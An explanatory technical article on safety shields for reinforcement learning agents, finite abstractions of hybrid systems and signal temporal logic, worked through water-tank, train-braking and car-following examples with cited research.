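# Signal temporal logic and hybrid-system models for specifying safety in continuous environments

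## Safety filters for learning agents and the finite models behind them

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that vary continuously over time, such as the speed of a vehicle or the temperature of a room. A hybrid-system model is a mathematical description of a system that follows differential equations and also switches between discrete modes, as a train does when its driver releases the throttle and applies the brake. Engineers use both to state and prove safety properties of physical machines. One use is for agents that learn their behaviour in training, because no one can tell by reading a program whether such agents will ever do something dangerous.

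The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many repetitions, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as it can find. This process does not rule out accidents, because the agent learns what an action does largely by trying it. Subtracting reward for collisions discourages them but does not make them impossible. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the remedies into reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs. They focus on blocking, or shielding, because it can carry a formal guarantee. A shield is a run-time component that checks each action the agent proposes and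 replaces it if it would lead somewhere unsafe. The check does not depend on how the agent chose the action, so the agent can be a neural network of any size.

The shield does need a precise statement of what counts as unsafe, and a model of what the environment can do next.

### Requirements as formulas

Under a safety requirement, something bad must never happen, and under a liveness requirement, something good must eventually happen. A finite recording can show that a safety requirement has been violated. For example, a recording that ends at the moment of a collision refutes "the drone never collides". No finite recording can refute the liveness requirement "the drone eventually reaches its destination", since the drone might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety requirement, because a 30-minute recording can refute "the drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes".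 Designers usually want both kinds of requirement, since a drone can satisfy many safety requirements by never taking off.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, expresses such requirements over a sequence of discrete steps. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. For propositions p and q, G p means that p holds at every step, F p means that p holds at some step, X p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds at every step until then. The operators can be nested, so GF p means that p holds at infinitely many steps.

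*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an agent that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank with as little energy as possible by opening and closing the inflow valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to protect the valve. With one step per second, the first requirement is G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). The second is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) for closing the valve, and the same formula with "open" and "close" swapped for opening it.

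No controller could meet these requirements in an arbitrary environment. If water flowed in at 50 litres a second, opening the valve for three seconds would flood the tank, and never opening it would let the tank run dry. The designers therefore also write down that they assume an inflow of 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres a second at all times. Such statements are called assumptions about the environment, and the requirements that depend on them are called guarantees by the system.

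GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of LTL with this split built in. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, derive their shields from it. A GR(1) formula has the shape

(initₑ ∧ G stepₑ ∧ GF goalₑ) → (initₛ ∧ G stepₛ ∧ GF goalₛ)

with the environment's assumptions on the left and the system's guarantees on the right. Each side consists of a condition on the starting state, a rule that relates every step to the one after it, and one or more goals that must come true again and again. Designers accept the restricted shape for the sake of speed. Computing a controller from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas for GR(1) the time is polynomial in the number of states. The arrow in the middle has a less welcome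 effect. An implication with a false left side is true, so once the environment has broken an assumption, the formula asks nothing more of the system.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis computes a controller that meets the specification no matter what the environment does, as long as the environment obeys the assumptions. The standard method treats the problem as a game on a finite graph. In each round the environment picks a move that the assumptions allow and the system picks an action, and the two choices determine the next state. In a safety game the system wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can guarantee a win. A specification is realizable if a winning controller exists. If none does, the designer has to weaken a guarantee or assume more about the environment.

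The algorithm for solving a safety game works backwards from the unsafe states. It starts with the set of these states and repeatedly adds every state in which, for each action open to the agent, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. When there are no more states to add, those outside the set form the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph. They give the example of a drone crossing a grid of cells in a south-westerly wind. In one cell beside a building, the drone can go north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a crash. The algorithm marks this cell as dangerous, then looks for cells from which the wind can force the drone into it, and repeats the search from those cells.

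The result can contain limits that no one wrote into the specification. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues build a game of 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time 2 litres could enter each second and nothing might flow out, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres. The valve must also stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed it must stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain away.

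Liveness goals make the game harder, but the same approach still works. The winning region of a GR(1) game contains only states from which the system can also keep reaching its recurring goals. A shield built on that region keeps the agent out of dead ends, for example by stopping a drone from draining the battery it needs for the rest of the trip. It does not make the agent pursue the goal, and Georgescu and colleagues state explicitly that their shield keeps liveness achievable without enforcing it.

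### One decision, step by step

All of this computation can take place before the agent starts. What remains at run time is close to a table look-up.

1. The agent's state may be a camera image or a list of real numbers, while the game knows only propositions. A labelling function bridges the gap by mapping each state to the propositions that are true in it. Georgescu and colleagues use a second labelling function for actions, so that a concrete motor command counts as, say, "pump on".
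2. The shield combines the label with its own memory of where the play stands, such as how many seconds ago the valve opened. It then looks up the permitted actions, meaning those that keep the play inside the winning region whatever the environment does next.
3. If the proposed action is on the list, it goes through unchanged. If not, the shield substitutes a permitted one. Georgescu and colleagues either follow a ranking of the actions, for instance by the agent's own estimates of their value, or draw one at random from the permitted set.

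If the agent proposes "open" when the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been shut for some time, the shield therefore sends "close" to the valve instead. A shield can also act before the agent, giving it a list of permitted actions to choose from. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, whereas a shield placed after the agent works even with a policy that has finished training.

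Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, so the shield never leaves the agent stuck. The shield also interferes as little as its model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. If the model is cautious and allows for many things that never happen, the shield will still block many actions.

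### Conditions on the guarantee

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantee is "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep the agent from ever reaching a state labelled "collision", but the guarantee can fail if a vision system doesn't recognise the obstacle and apply the label. It can also fail if the finite model lists a dangerous state as harmless.

Alshiekh and colleagues require the finite model to be conservative, meaning that it must include every behaviour of the real environment, though it may include others that never occur. Their proof shows that a run can violate the specification only after the environment has done something the model excludes. The construction treats any such event as a win for the system, because the controller is not required to meet the specification in an environment it was not built for. The game then moves to what they call a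 paradise state, where no action can lose. For a shield, this means that every action is permitted and filtering stops as soon as the model proves wrong. Georgescu and colleagues describe the shield's behaviour after a broken assumption as undefined, and they contribute a procedure that repairs the specification during the run.

The repaired specification is still a GR(1) formula over true-or-false propositions, which the paper's conclusion lists as a limitation. GR(1) requires a finite, discrete abstraction of the state, and domains with rich continuous dynamics "may resist clean logical discretization". For future work, the paper suggests more expressive logics such as STL, or formalisms that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. It remains open whether such formalisms could replace the finite game, and whether anyone could still revise a specification written in them while the agent is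 running.

Shield computation already handles models with billions of states, so the number of states is only part of the difficulty. Writing the model and the labels is often harder. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software library in which the user supplies the labelling as a short program. Where the model is coarser than the observations, that program has to convert continuous values into discrete ones. They report that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning so far, which they attribute to missing tools and the effort and expertise that modelling takes.

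### A train that must stop

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train on a straight track. The train, at position x with speed v, must stop at or before position e, which the network's scheduler has assigned to it. Once in every control cycle of at most T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. The paper leaves these quantities as symbols. As a numerical example, let e = 100 m, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s.

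A train that brakes from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 m/s this is 20²/(2·5) = 40 m, so the train can still be saved only if x ≤ 60 m. In general the condition is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

and the positions and speeds that satisfy it form the safe set, the continuous counterpart of a winning region. A train at 61 m doing 20 m/s has broken no rule yet, but it will.

Accelerating safely requires more room. In one second of acceleration from 20 m/s, the train covers vT + AT²/2 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s, from which it needs another 48.4 m to stop. The total is 69.4 m, so at 20 m/s the shield can permit acceleration only up to x = 30.6 m. Between 30.6 m and 60 m, it permits only braking.

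Suppose a designer models the train as a finite game and begins with a single proposition, "can still stop", which is true inside the safe set. The designer must then specify how acceleration affects this proposition. At 20 m/s, one second of acceleration leaves it true if the train starts at x = 20 m but makes it false if the train starts at x = 50 m. Both starting states carry the same label, so a conservative model must allow for either outcome. The resulting shield forbids acceleration everywhere, so a train that starts from rest never moves.

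A second proposition, "can accelerate for one cycle and still stop", would repair the model completely. But to define it, the designer has to solve the equations of motion by hand, which is work the game was supposed to do. The algebra is easy for one train on one line, but it may be too hard for a robot arm working near a person. The designer then has to go back to dividing the continuous state into pieces and hope that they are small enough.

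STL avoids propositions of this sort. A formula can refer directly to the train's position and require that it stay at or below 100 m at all times, or require that the speed fall to zero within a stated number of seconds. However, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, point out that verification and synthesis are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL, which means that no single algorithm can settle every case. The STL formula specifies only what must hold. A separate hybrid model describes how the train responds to each command, using the figures for A, B and T and the equations x′ = v and v′ = a, with a new choice of a in each cycle. A synthesis method needs both to find a controller, so Tumova and colleagues pose each of their synthesis problems with a model and a specification as inputs.

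## Turning a continuous system into a finite one, and what is lost

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that answers every such question exactly, but approximation is still possible. A common approach is to build a finite abstraction, a finite-state model whose behaviours include, in a defined sense, all those of the continuous system. An engineer can then solve a game on the finite model and run the resulting controller on the real machine. The finite model also allows behaviours that the continuous system never produces, and the controller has to guard against them.

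### From the train to a grid of cells

The construction first partitions the state space into cells, usually with a rectangular grid. In the earlier example of the train that must stop by 100 m, each cell could span 10 m of track and 5 m/s of speed, with a separate row of cells for a train at rest. One cell then contains every state in which the train is between 30 and 40 m and moving at 20 to 25 m/s.

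Next, a program works out which cells the system can reach from each cell under each input. If a train at position x and speed v brakes for one second, and v is at least 5 m/s, it ends up at x + v − 2.5 with speed v − 5. From the cell just described, braking takes the train to positions between 47.5 and 62.5 m and speeds between 15 and 20 m/s, so the program draws arrows labelled "brake" to the three cells that cover 40 to 70 m in the next lower speed band.

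With harder equations, the exact set of successors usually cannot be computed. The program instead computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, and draws an arrow to every cell that set touches. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on a model of a vehicle that steers round an obstacle by a fixed rule. On a grid of 216,000 cells, simple bounding boxes gave each cell 9.6 successors on average and took 9 seconds to build. Polytopes, which fit the true set more closely, reduced the average to 8.7 and took 162 seconds.

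The requirements must also be stated in terms of grid cells. A cell counts as satisfying a predicate such as "clearance is at least 5 metres" only if every point in the cell satisfies it, so a cell that straddles the edge of a forbidden area counts as forbidden. The backward algorithm for safety games then runs on the cells. At run time, the controller or shield uses the cell containing the measured state as the label and looks up the permitted inputs for it.

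### Why the controller still works on the real system

If a system has no inputs, a finite model is sound for safety as long as it contains every real trajectory. Then, if no trajectory of the model enters an unsafe cell, no real trajectory enters an unsafe state. This condition is not enough for a system with inputs, because the controller picks the input, while disturbances and the rounding to cells determine which successor follows. A sound model must allow the controller only the choices it has in the real system, and must include every successor that could follow each choice.

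Alternating simulation makes this precise. It is a relation between real states x and abstract states q, with the following property for every related pair:

for every input available in q there is an input available in x such that, for every real successor x′ of x, there is an abstract successor q′ of q related to x′.

The relation is named for its alternation of "for every" and "there is". *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approximate version that most of the field uses, in which the outputs of related states must also lie within a fixed distance ε of each other.

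This definition allows the real input to differ from the abstract one, so the real controller may have to translate each input and keep track of the abstract state it is following. The feedback refinement relation, which Reissig, Weber and Rungger introduced, avoids both. Janssens, Banse and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control*, restate its two conditions. For every state x and every cell q related to it:

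1. Every input available in q is also available in x.
2. For each such input u, every cell related to a possible successor of x under u is among the successors of q under u.

We can prove that the controller carries over by following a run step by step. Suppose the train is in cell q and the solution of the game permits the input u there. Condition 1 guarantees that the train can carry out u. Condition 2 guarantees that whichever cell the train lands in was covered by the game, so the solution permits an input there too. The sequence of cells that the real train visits is therefore a run of the finite model under its own controller. Every such run meets the abstract specification, so the train meets the real specification.

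The argument runs in one direction only. If the game on the grid has no winning controller, the real system may still have one.

### What a cell forgets

A train at 40 m and 25 m/s stops at 40 + 25²/10 = 102.5 m, which is too far. That state is a corner of the cell from 30 to 40 m and 20 to 25 m/s, so the game rejects the whole cell, even though only about 1.3 per cent of its area lies outside the safe set. A train at the opposite corner, at 30 m and 20 m/s, would stop at 70 m.

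The game also rejects some cells in which every train is safe. In the cell from 20 to 30 m in the same speed band, for example, even the train that goes farthest stops at 92.5 m. The game rejects this cell because the finite model records only which cell the train is in. After one second of braking the train may be as far as 52.5 m, which puts it in the cell from 50 to 60 m, so the model has to allow for a train at almost 60 m. The next second of braking leads to 77.5 m, which becomes almost 80 m, and the one after that leads to 92.5 m, which becomes almost 100 m. One more second takes the train past the limit. A run like this, in which some real train can make each step but no real train can make all of them in a row, is called spurious.

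Solving the whole game by hand gives these limits:

| Speed (m/s) | Every train in the band can stop if it is before | The game accepts cells up to |
|---|---|---|
| at rest | 100 m | 100 m |
| 0–5 | 97.5 m | 90 m |
| 5–10 | 90 m | 80 m |
| 10–15 | 77.5 m | 60 m |
| 15–20 | 60 m | 40 m |
| 20–25 | 37.5 m | 10 m |

The loss grows with speed because a faster train needs more steps to stop, and every step rounds its position up again. Position cells of 1 m would raise the limit in the fastest band from 10 to 35 m but would require ten times as many cells. The partition also needs the separate row for trains at rest. Without it, the game would reject every cell on the line, because a stopped train would share a cell with trains moving at up to 5 m/s. The model would then let the stopped train creep forward a little in every braking step until it passed 100 m.

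### What happens between two ticks of the clock

A shorter control cycle lets the controller react sooner, but it can make a grid model worse. Suppose the cycle is 0.1 s and the train runs at a steady 20 m/s, so it moves 2 m per step. From a 10 m cell, the train can land in the same cell or the next one, and the model contains an arrow for each.

One spurious run follows the first arrow forever, so it never leaves the cell. This rules out any proof of liveness, here that the train eventually arrives, because the model checker, the program that searches the finite model for violations, will report this run as a counterexample. Another spurious run always follows the second arrow and crosses 10 m every tenth of a second, an apparent speed of 100 m/s.

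A program can often prove that a train cannot stay in a cell forever. For the cell from 0 to 10 m, it moves the whole interval forward by one step and keeps the part still inside the cell, which runs from 2 to 10 m. Repeating this leaves 4 to 10 m, then 6 to 10 m, then 8 to 10 m, then nothing. Every train has left after five steps, so the program can delete the arrow from the cell to itself. In the vehicle example of Peper and colleagues, the checker used polytopes to prove the requirement for 19.5 per cent of the cells where it really holds, and such deletions raised this share to 40.1 per cent. With bounding boxes, the share rose only from 19.2 to 19.6 per cent.

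Deleting the arrow from the cell back to itself is harmless if the requirement is only that something happens "eventually", but it matters if there is a deadline. Real trains stay in the cell for several steps, and the model no longer counts that time.

Another remedy is to vary the length of the step. At 20 m/s, a step of 0.5 s moves the train exactly one cell, so both kinds of false run disappear. Long steps are bad near obstacles, though, because the controller has to hold its input for the whole step. Janssens and colleagues therefore let the controller choose a duration along with each input. In their test of a vehicle finding its way through a maze, the finite model had no controller with a single step length of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 s, and with 0.3 s the guaranteed worst-case travel time was 138.6 s. A model that offered all four lengths reduced this to 97.2 s. For a pendulum that has to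 swing upright, a model with five step lengths worked, although none of the five worked alone.

None of this covers the motion between two samples. Janssens and colleagues apply the obstacle condition to the states at the ends of the steps, as is common in discrete-time models. A train that moves 2 m per step can jump over a forbidden strip of track 1 m long without any sample falling inside it. There are two ways to fix this, both of which restrict the controller further. One is to compute all the states the system passes through during a step. A cruder one is to widen the strip by 1 m on each side, which is enough because every point on the train's path lies within 1 m of some sample.

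### The number of cells

Smaller cells reduce most of these losses, but a computer can handle only a limited number of cells. With 100 cells per axis, the train's two-dimensional state space has 10⁴ cells. A drone's state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, so the same resolution takes 10¹² cells. Storing one byte per cell would take a terabyte, not counting the arrows between cells. This exponential growth with the number of dimensions is called the curse of dimensionality.

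*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) proves that no partition can avoid this scalability problem, at least for average accuracy. It treats an abstraction as a form of lossy compression, which shrinks data by discarding detail. The encoder takes a trajectory and keeps only the cell in which it starts. The decoder takes that cell and returns every run of the finite model that begins there. The error for one trajectory is its squared distance from the most distant of these runs, averaged over the time steps. D is the average of this error over all starting states.

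Information theory has long had lower bounds on the size of a code for a given error. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer extend them to codes of this type, whose decoder returns a set instead of a single point. For a system with n state variables, the number of cells N must satisfy

log N ≥ C − (n/2) log D

where C depends on the dynamics and the length of the trajectories. D is a squared error, so halving the root-mean-square error divides D by 4 and adds n log 2 to the right-hand side. The minimum number of cells given by the bound therefore grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is 4 for the train and 64 for the drone. The constant C is larger for systems with more complicated trajectories, such as chaotic ones. For stable linear systems, whose trajectories all settle down to the same point, the lower bound on the average error tends to zero as the trajectories grow longer.

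The bound holds for cells of any shape, so a better partition can improve the constant but not the exponent. That improvement could be large. In a three-dimensional example, uniform grids had an average error about 100 times the bound. A partition that attained the bound would match the accuracy of those grids with about a thousandth of the cells, since 100^(3/2) = 1,000, but nobody has shown that such a partition exists for that system.

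Two features of the theorem limit its use for shields. It covers deterministic systems without control inputs, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave alternating simulation to future work. It also measures the average error over all starting states, whereas a safety proof needs accuracy mainly near the boundary of the safe set. For the train, that boundary is the curve x + v²/10 = 100. Halving the width of the cells along a curve doubles their number rather than quadrupling it, as refining the whole plane would. In six dimensions the corresponding factor is about 32 rather than 64, so the growth is still exponential in the number of dimensions.

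### Putting the cells where they matter

Several methods vary cell size across the state space. In *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) let the user set a different tolerance for each region. In their example, a system on the interval from 1 to 16 doubles its state at every step. With a tolerance of 0.5 everywhere, the smallest model has 32 states. If the tolerance grows from 0.5 at one end to 3 at the value 13, 8 states are enough. On their benchmarks, which also have no control inputs, the models were up to 50 per cent smaller than uniform grids derived from stability proofs.

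Counterexample-guided refinement uses the model checker's results to decide which cells to split. It starts with a coarse grid. When the checker finds a run that violates the requirement, the program tests whether any real trajectory could follow it. If none could, the program splits a cell along that run and tries again. The method performed poorly in two examples in the tutorial by Peper and colleagues. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, refinement with bounding boxes turned 400 cells into about 6,500 and raised the provable share from 8 to 43 per cent in 77 minutes. A uniform grid of 10,000 cells reached 84 per cent and took a fifth of a second to build. For the vehicle with the obstacle, refinement ran for 34 minutes and the share fell from 9.4 to 4.5 per cent.

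*S^3* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of cells fixed and moves the grid lines. It measures a grid's quality by how far a run of the finite model can stray from the real trajectories, which for the slow-moving train above would register the apparent 100 m/s. Computing this measure exactly takes seconds or minutes per grid, so the method uses a smooth approximation that takes about a hundredth of a second, and improves the grid by gradient descent. On the vehicle problem with 125,000 cells, the checker could verify 24.9 per cent of the truly safe volume with the optimised grid, against 22.0 per cent with a rival method that adjusts only the proportions of the cells. With 1,000,000 cells, it verified 78.6 per cent with the optimised grid and 80.6 per cent with the rival method. Halving the width of the cells did far more than rearranging them, which fits the view that a good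 partition mainly improves the constant.

A grid can give more conclusive results for monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The train is monotone because starting further along the track or at a higher speed never leaves it further back or slower. For monotone systems with requirements that set only upper limits, Saoud and colleagues build two finite models, an upper and a lower one. A controller for the upper model carries over to the real system, and if the lower model has no controller, neither does the real system.

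In the cell from 70 to 80 m and 20 to 25 m/s, the slowest, rearmost train needs until 110 m to stop, so no controller can stop any train in that cell in time. In the cell from 30 to 40 m, the slowest, rearmost train stops at 70 m and the fastest, foremost one at 102.5 m, so a finer grid is needed to decide whether the cell is safe. Saoud and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid makes the gap between the two models as small as the designer wants. The designer can then tell whether synthesis failed because of the machine or the grid. The method does not extend directly to a requirement such as staying between two walls, which sets both a lower and an upper limit.

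### Arrows drawn from samples

If no one has equations for the system, or if the bounding sets are too loose, a program can run a simulator from many states and draw only the arrows it observes. These arrows are all real, so the model has no spurious single steps. But it may lack an arrow that the real system can follow, in which case the proof of soundness fails. When Janssens and colleagues built their maze model this way, they could use steps of up to 1.9 s and obtained a worst-case time of 94.1 s instead of 97.2 s, but their theorem no longer applied.

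Statistics can put a number on what is missing. If N samples drawn uniformly from the state space produce c₁ arrows that appear exactly once, then with confidence 1 − δ the total probability of all unseen arrows is at most

c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N).

In an example from Peper and colleagues, 10,000 samples include 12 arrows seen exactly once, and the unseen arrows have a total probability below 9.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For the vehicle on its grid of 216,000 cells, they needed about 19 million samples to get this total below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. They add that the model then contains every arrow with a probability of at least 1 per cent. That assurance is empty on this grid, because no arrow can be likelier than the cell it starts from, and uniform sampling picks any one cell with a probability of about 1 in 216,000. The bound on the total is informative,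 but it weights arrows by volume, so a thin region from which the vehicle hits the obstacle adds very little to the total.

Other methods give each transition a range of probabilities, which turns the finite model into an interval Markov decision process. A controller computed from this model comes with a lower bound on its probability of meeting the specification, and the bound holds with a stated confidence.

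*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses sampling to build shields for learning agents. The method partitions the state space of a hybrid system into a grid, picks sample points systematically in each cell, simulates every action from each point and solves the resulting safety game. Simulation suits systems whose state jumps, because a jump can split the set of states reachable from a single cell into separate pieces that a bounding box would cover only very loosely. Brorholt and colleagues state that the method cannot give hard safety guarantees, and they offer statistical evidence of safety from test runs instead. Their shields worked better when restricting the agent's actions during training than when correcting a trained policy.

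### Where a grid is still the better choice

A grid is most useful for systems with two or three continuous variables and an irregular safe set, such as one with holes or several separate parts. The backward search finds this set cell by cell, so the designer does not have to guess its shape. Shields that query a solver about each action need no grid and can handle more dimensions, but someone has to supply or compute a formula for the safe set. A grid also lets the designer use algorithms for finite games, including those for GR(1), to specify recurring goals as well as safety. At run time, the table look-up is very fast and takes a predictable amount of time.

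An engineer can revise a requirement without recomputing the arrows, which depend on the dynamics and not on the requirements. A new speed limit or a newly closed stretch of track requires only new labels and another run of the solver. For their million-cell model, Peper and colleagues needed about 18 minutes to optimise and build the grid, but only 19 seconds to check a requirement on it with the controller fixed. A change in the dynamics takes more computation. If rain cuts the train's braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s², the arrows for "brake" no longer cover what the train can do, and the program has to compute them again for every cell.

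## Signal temporal logic: stating requirements on real-valued signals

On a grid, an engineer has to round every requirement to whole cells. Signal temporal logic keeps the numbers in the formula, so a minimum clearance of 20 metres stays 20 metres instead of moving to the nearest cell boundary. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced the logic in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* so that a program could check whether a simulated signal met a written requirement, a more modest purpose than synthesis. Designers of analogue circuits could use such a program because they relied on simulation, as formal verification was too hard for all but trivial continuous systems. Maler and Ničković took a bounded part of MITL, an existing logic with real-time deadlines, and added a fixed mapping from continuous values to true-or-false propositions.

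### Formulas with deadlines

The smallest formula is a predicate μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ turns the signal values at one moment into a single number. For a clearance d of at least 20 m, μ is d − 20, and for a clearance of at most 30 m it is 30 − d. Larger formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= μ(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

so a formula is either a predicate or a combination of smaller formulas using "not", "and" or "until". The interval [a,b] counts from the moment t at which one evaluates the formula:

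- G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ holds at t if φ₂ holds at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ holds at every moment from t until t′.

"Eventually", F[a,b] φ, is short for true U[a,b] φ, and "always", G[a,b] φ, is short for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, so neither needs its own rule in the grammar. A temporal operator without an interval covers the whole future. A signal satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. Unlike LTL, STL has no "next" operator, because in continuous time no moment comes directly after another.

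For the train that must stop by 100 m, a designer could write G(x ≤ 100) ∧ F[0,30](v ≤ 0), which adds a deadline of 30 seconds for coming to rest. Much of the logic's usefulness comes from nesting. In a later article, Maler and Ničković describe a signal x that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is

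G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1)).

The time interval for the inner "always" is measured from the moment that satisfies the "eventually", so the calm period may begin as late as 600 units after the trigger and end 900 units after it.

### A margin as well as a verdict

Under these rules, a car that keeps a clearance of 20.1 m and one that keeps 80 m both pass. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2023), in *RTAMT*, credit Fainekos and Pappas with first replacing the verdict of a temporal logic by a distance. Donzé and Maler adapted the idea to STL in 2010. The resulting number, the robustness ρ, follows the structure of the formula:

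| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t until t′ |

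Suppose a car is catching up with a lorry. Within five seconds it should close the gap to 30 m or less, and it must never come nearer than 20 m. A sensor measures the clearance once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| d − 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 − d | −70 | −50 | −30 | −12 | 1 | 9 |

The robustness of G[0,5](d ≥ 20) is the minimum of the third row, which is 1. The robustness of F[0,5](d ≤ 30) is the maximum of the fourth row, which is 9. The robustness of their conjunction is the smaller of these values, 1. If the last measurement were 18 m instead of 21 m, the third row would end in −2 and the fourth in 12. The robustness of both the "always" formula and the conjunction would then be −2.

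Published definitions of "until" differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the moment φ₂ becomes true. The difference changes the robustness of (d ≥ 25) U[0,5] (d ≤ 30) on the original measurements. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not require φ₁ to hold at that moment. The best choice is then t′ = 5, where d ≤ 30 has a margin of 9 and d ≥ 25 had a margin of at least 4 up to then, so the robustness is 4. Tumova and colleagues include the last moment when they compute robustness. The clearance of 21 m at t′ = 5 then gives d ≥ 25 a margin of −4, so the best choice moves to t′ = 4 and the robustness is 1. Anyone comparing figures from two tools has to check which definition each one uses.

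### Disturbances smaller than the margin

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the basic theorem about the sign: if the robustness is positive, the signal satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the signal violates it. The size of the number is informative too, provided that the designer has scaled the predicates suitably. Scaling is suitable if a change in the signal never changes μ by more than its own size, in symbols |μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. Then the following holds:

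If ρ(φ, t) = r with r ≠ 0, a disturbance that moves the signal by less than |r| at every moment does not change the verdict.

The proof takes each rule in the table in turn. If the signal moves by at most ε at every moment, no predicate changes by more than ε. The minimum or maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any of them, and a minus sign does not affect the size of a change. The robustness of the whole formula therefore changes by at most ε. If ε is smaller than |r|, the robustness keeps its sign, so the verdict stays the same. For the car, the requirement to stay at least 20 m away still holds under any sensor error below 1 m.

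Many functions μ describe the same condition, and their scaling changes the robustness value. The predicate 10(d − 20) ≥ 0 is equivalent to d − 20 ≥ 0, but its robustness on the same drive is 10, even though an error just over 1 m can still change the verdict. The problem is harder to spot with nonlinear predicates. The train's safe set is 100 − x − v²/10 ≥ 0. At 50 m and a measured speed of 20 m/s, the left side is 10, but if the train is actually moving at 22.5 m/s, the value is −0.6 and the train cannot stop in time.

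The theorem gives a guaranteed margin, which may be smaller than the true one. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the true margin, called the robustness degree, as how far one can perturb a signal before the formula's truth value changes. Computing ρ from the formula is easier, but ρ can be smaller than the robustness degree. For example, every clearance satisfies d ≥ 20 ∨ d ≤ 25, so no disturbance can violate this formula, yet ρ is only 3 at d = 22.

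A robustness of exactly 0 does not show whether a requirement is satisfied. A car at 20 m satisfies d ≥ 20 and violates ¬(d ≥ 20), both with robustness 0. A carelessly worded requirement can cause this problem. The train's requirement F[0,30](v ≤ 0) has a robustness of at most 0, because a train that does not reverse never has a negative speed. Even a train that stops completely therefore has a robustness of only 0. Replacing v ≤ 0 with v ≤ 0.1 gives the stopped train a robustness of 0.1.

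### Margins in time

The robustness values so far measure changes in the signal's value, but Donzé and Maler also defined a robustness in time, which measures how far one can shift the signal earlier or later. For a single predicate, the left time robustness at time t is how long the predicate has had its present truth value, and the right time robustness is how long it will keep it. Both are negated if the predicate is false. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) gives the recursive definitions for whole formulas, which again use minima and maxima.

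The car must come within 30 m by 5 s, and it first does so at 4 s. At the deadline, the predicate d ≤ 30 has been true for one second, so F[0,5](d ≤ 30) has a left time robustness of 1 s. The car would still meet the deadline if the whole signal were delayed by one second.

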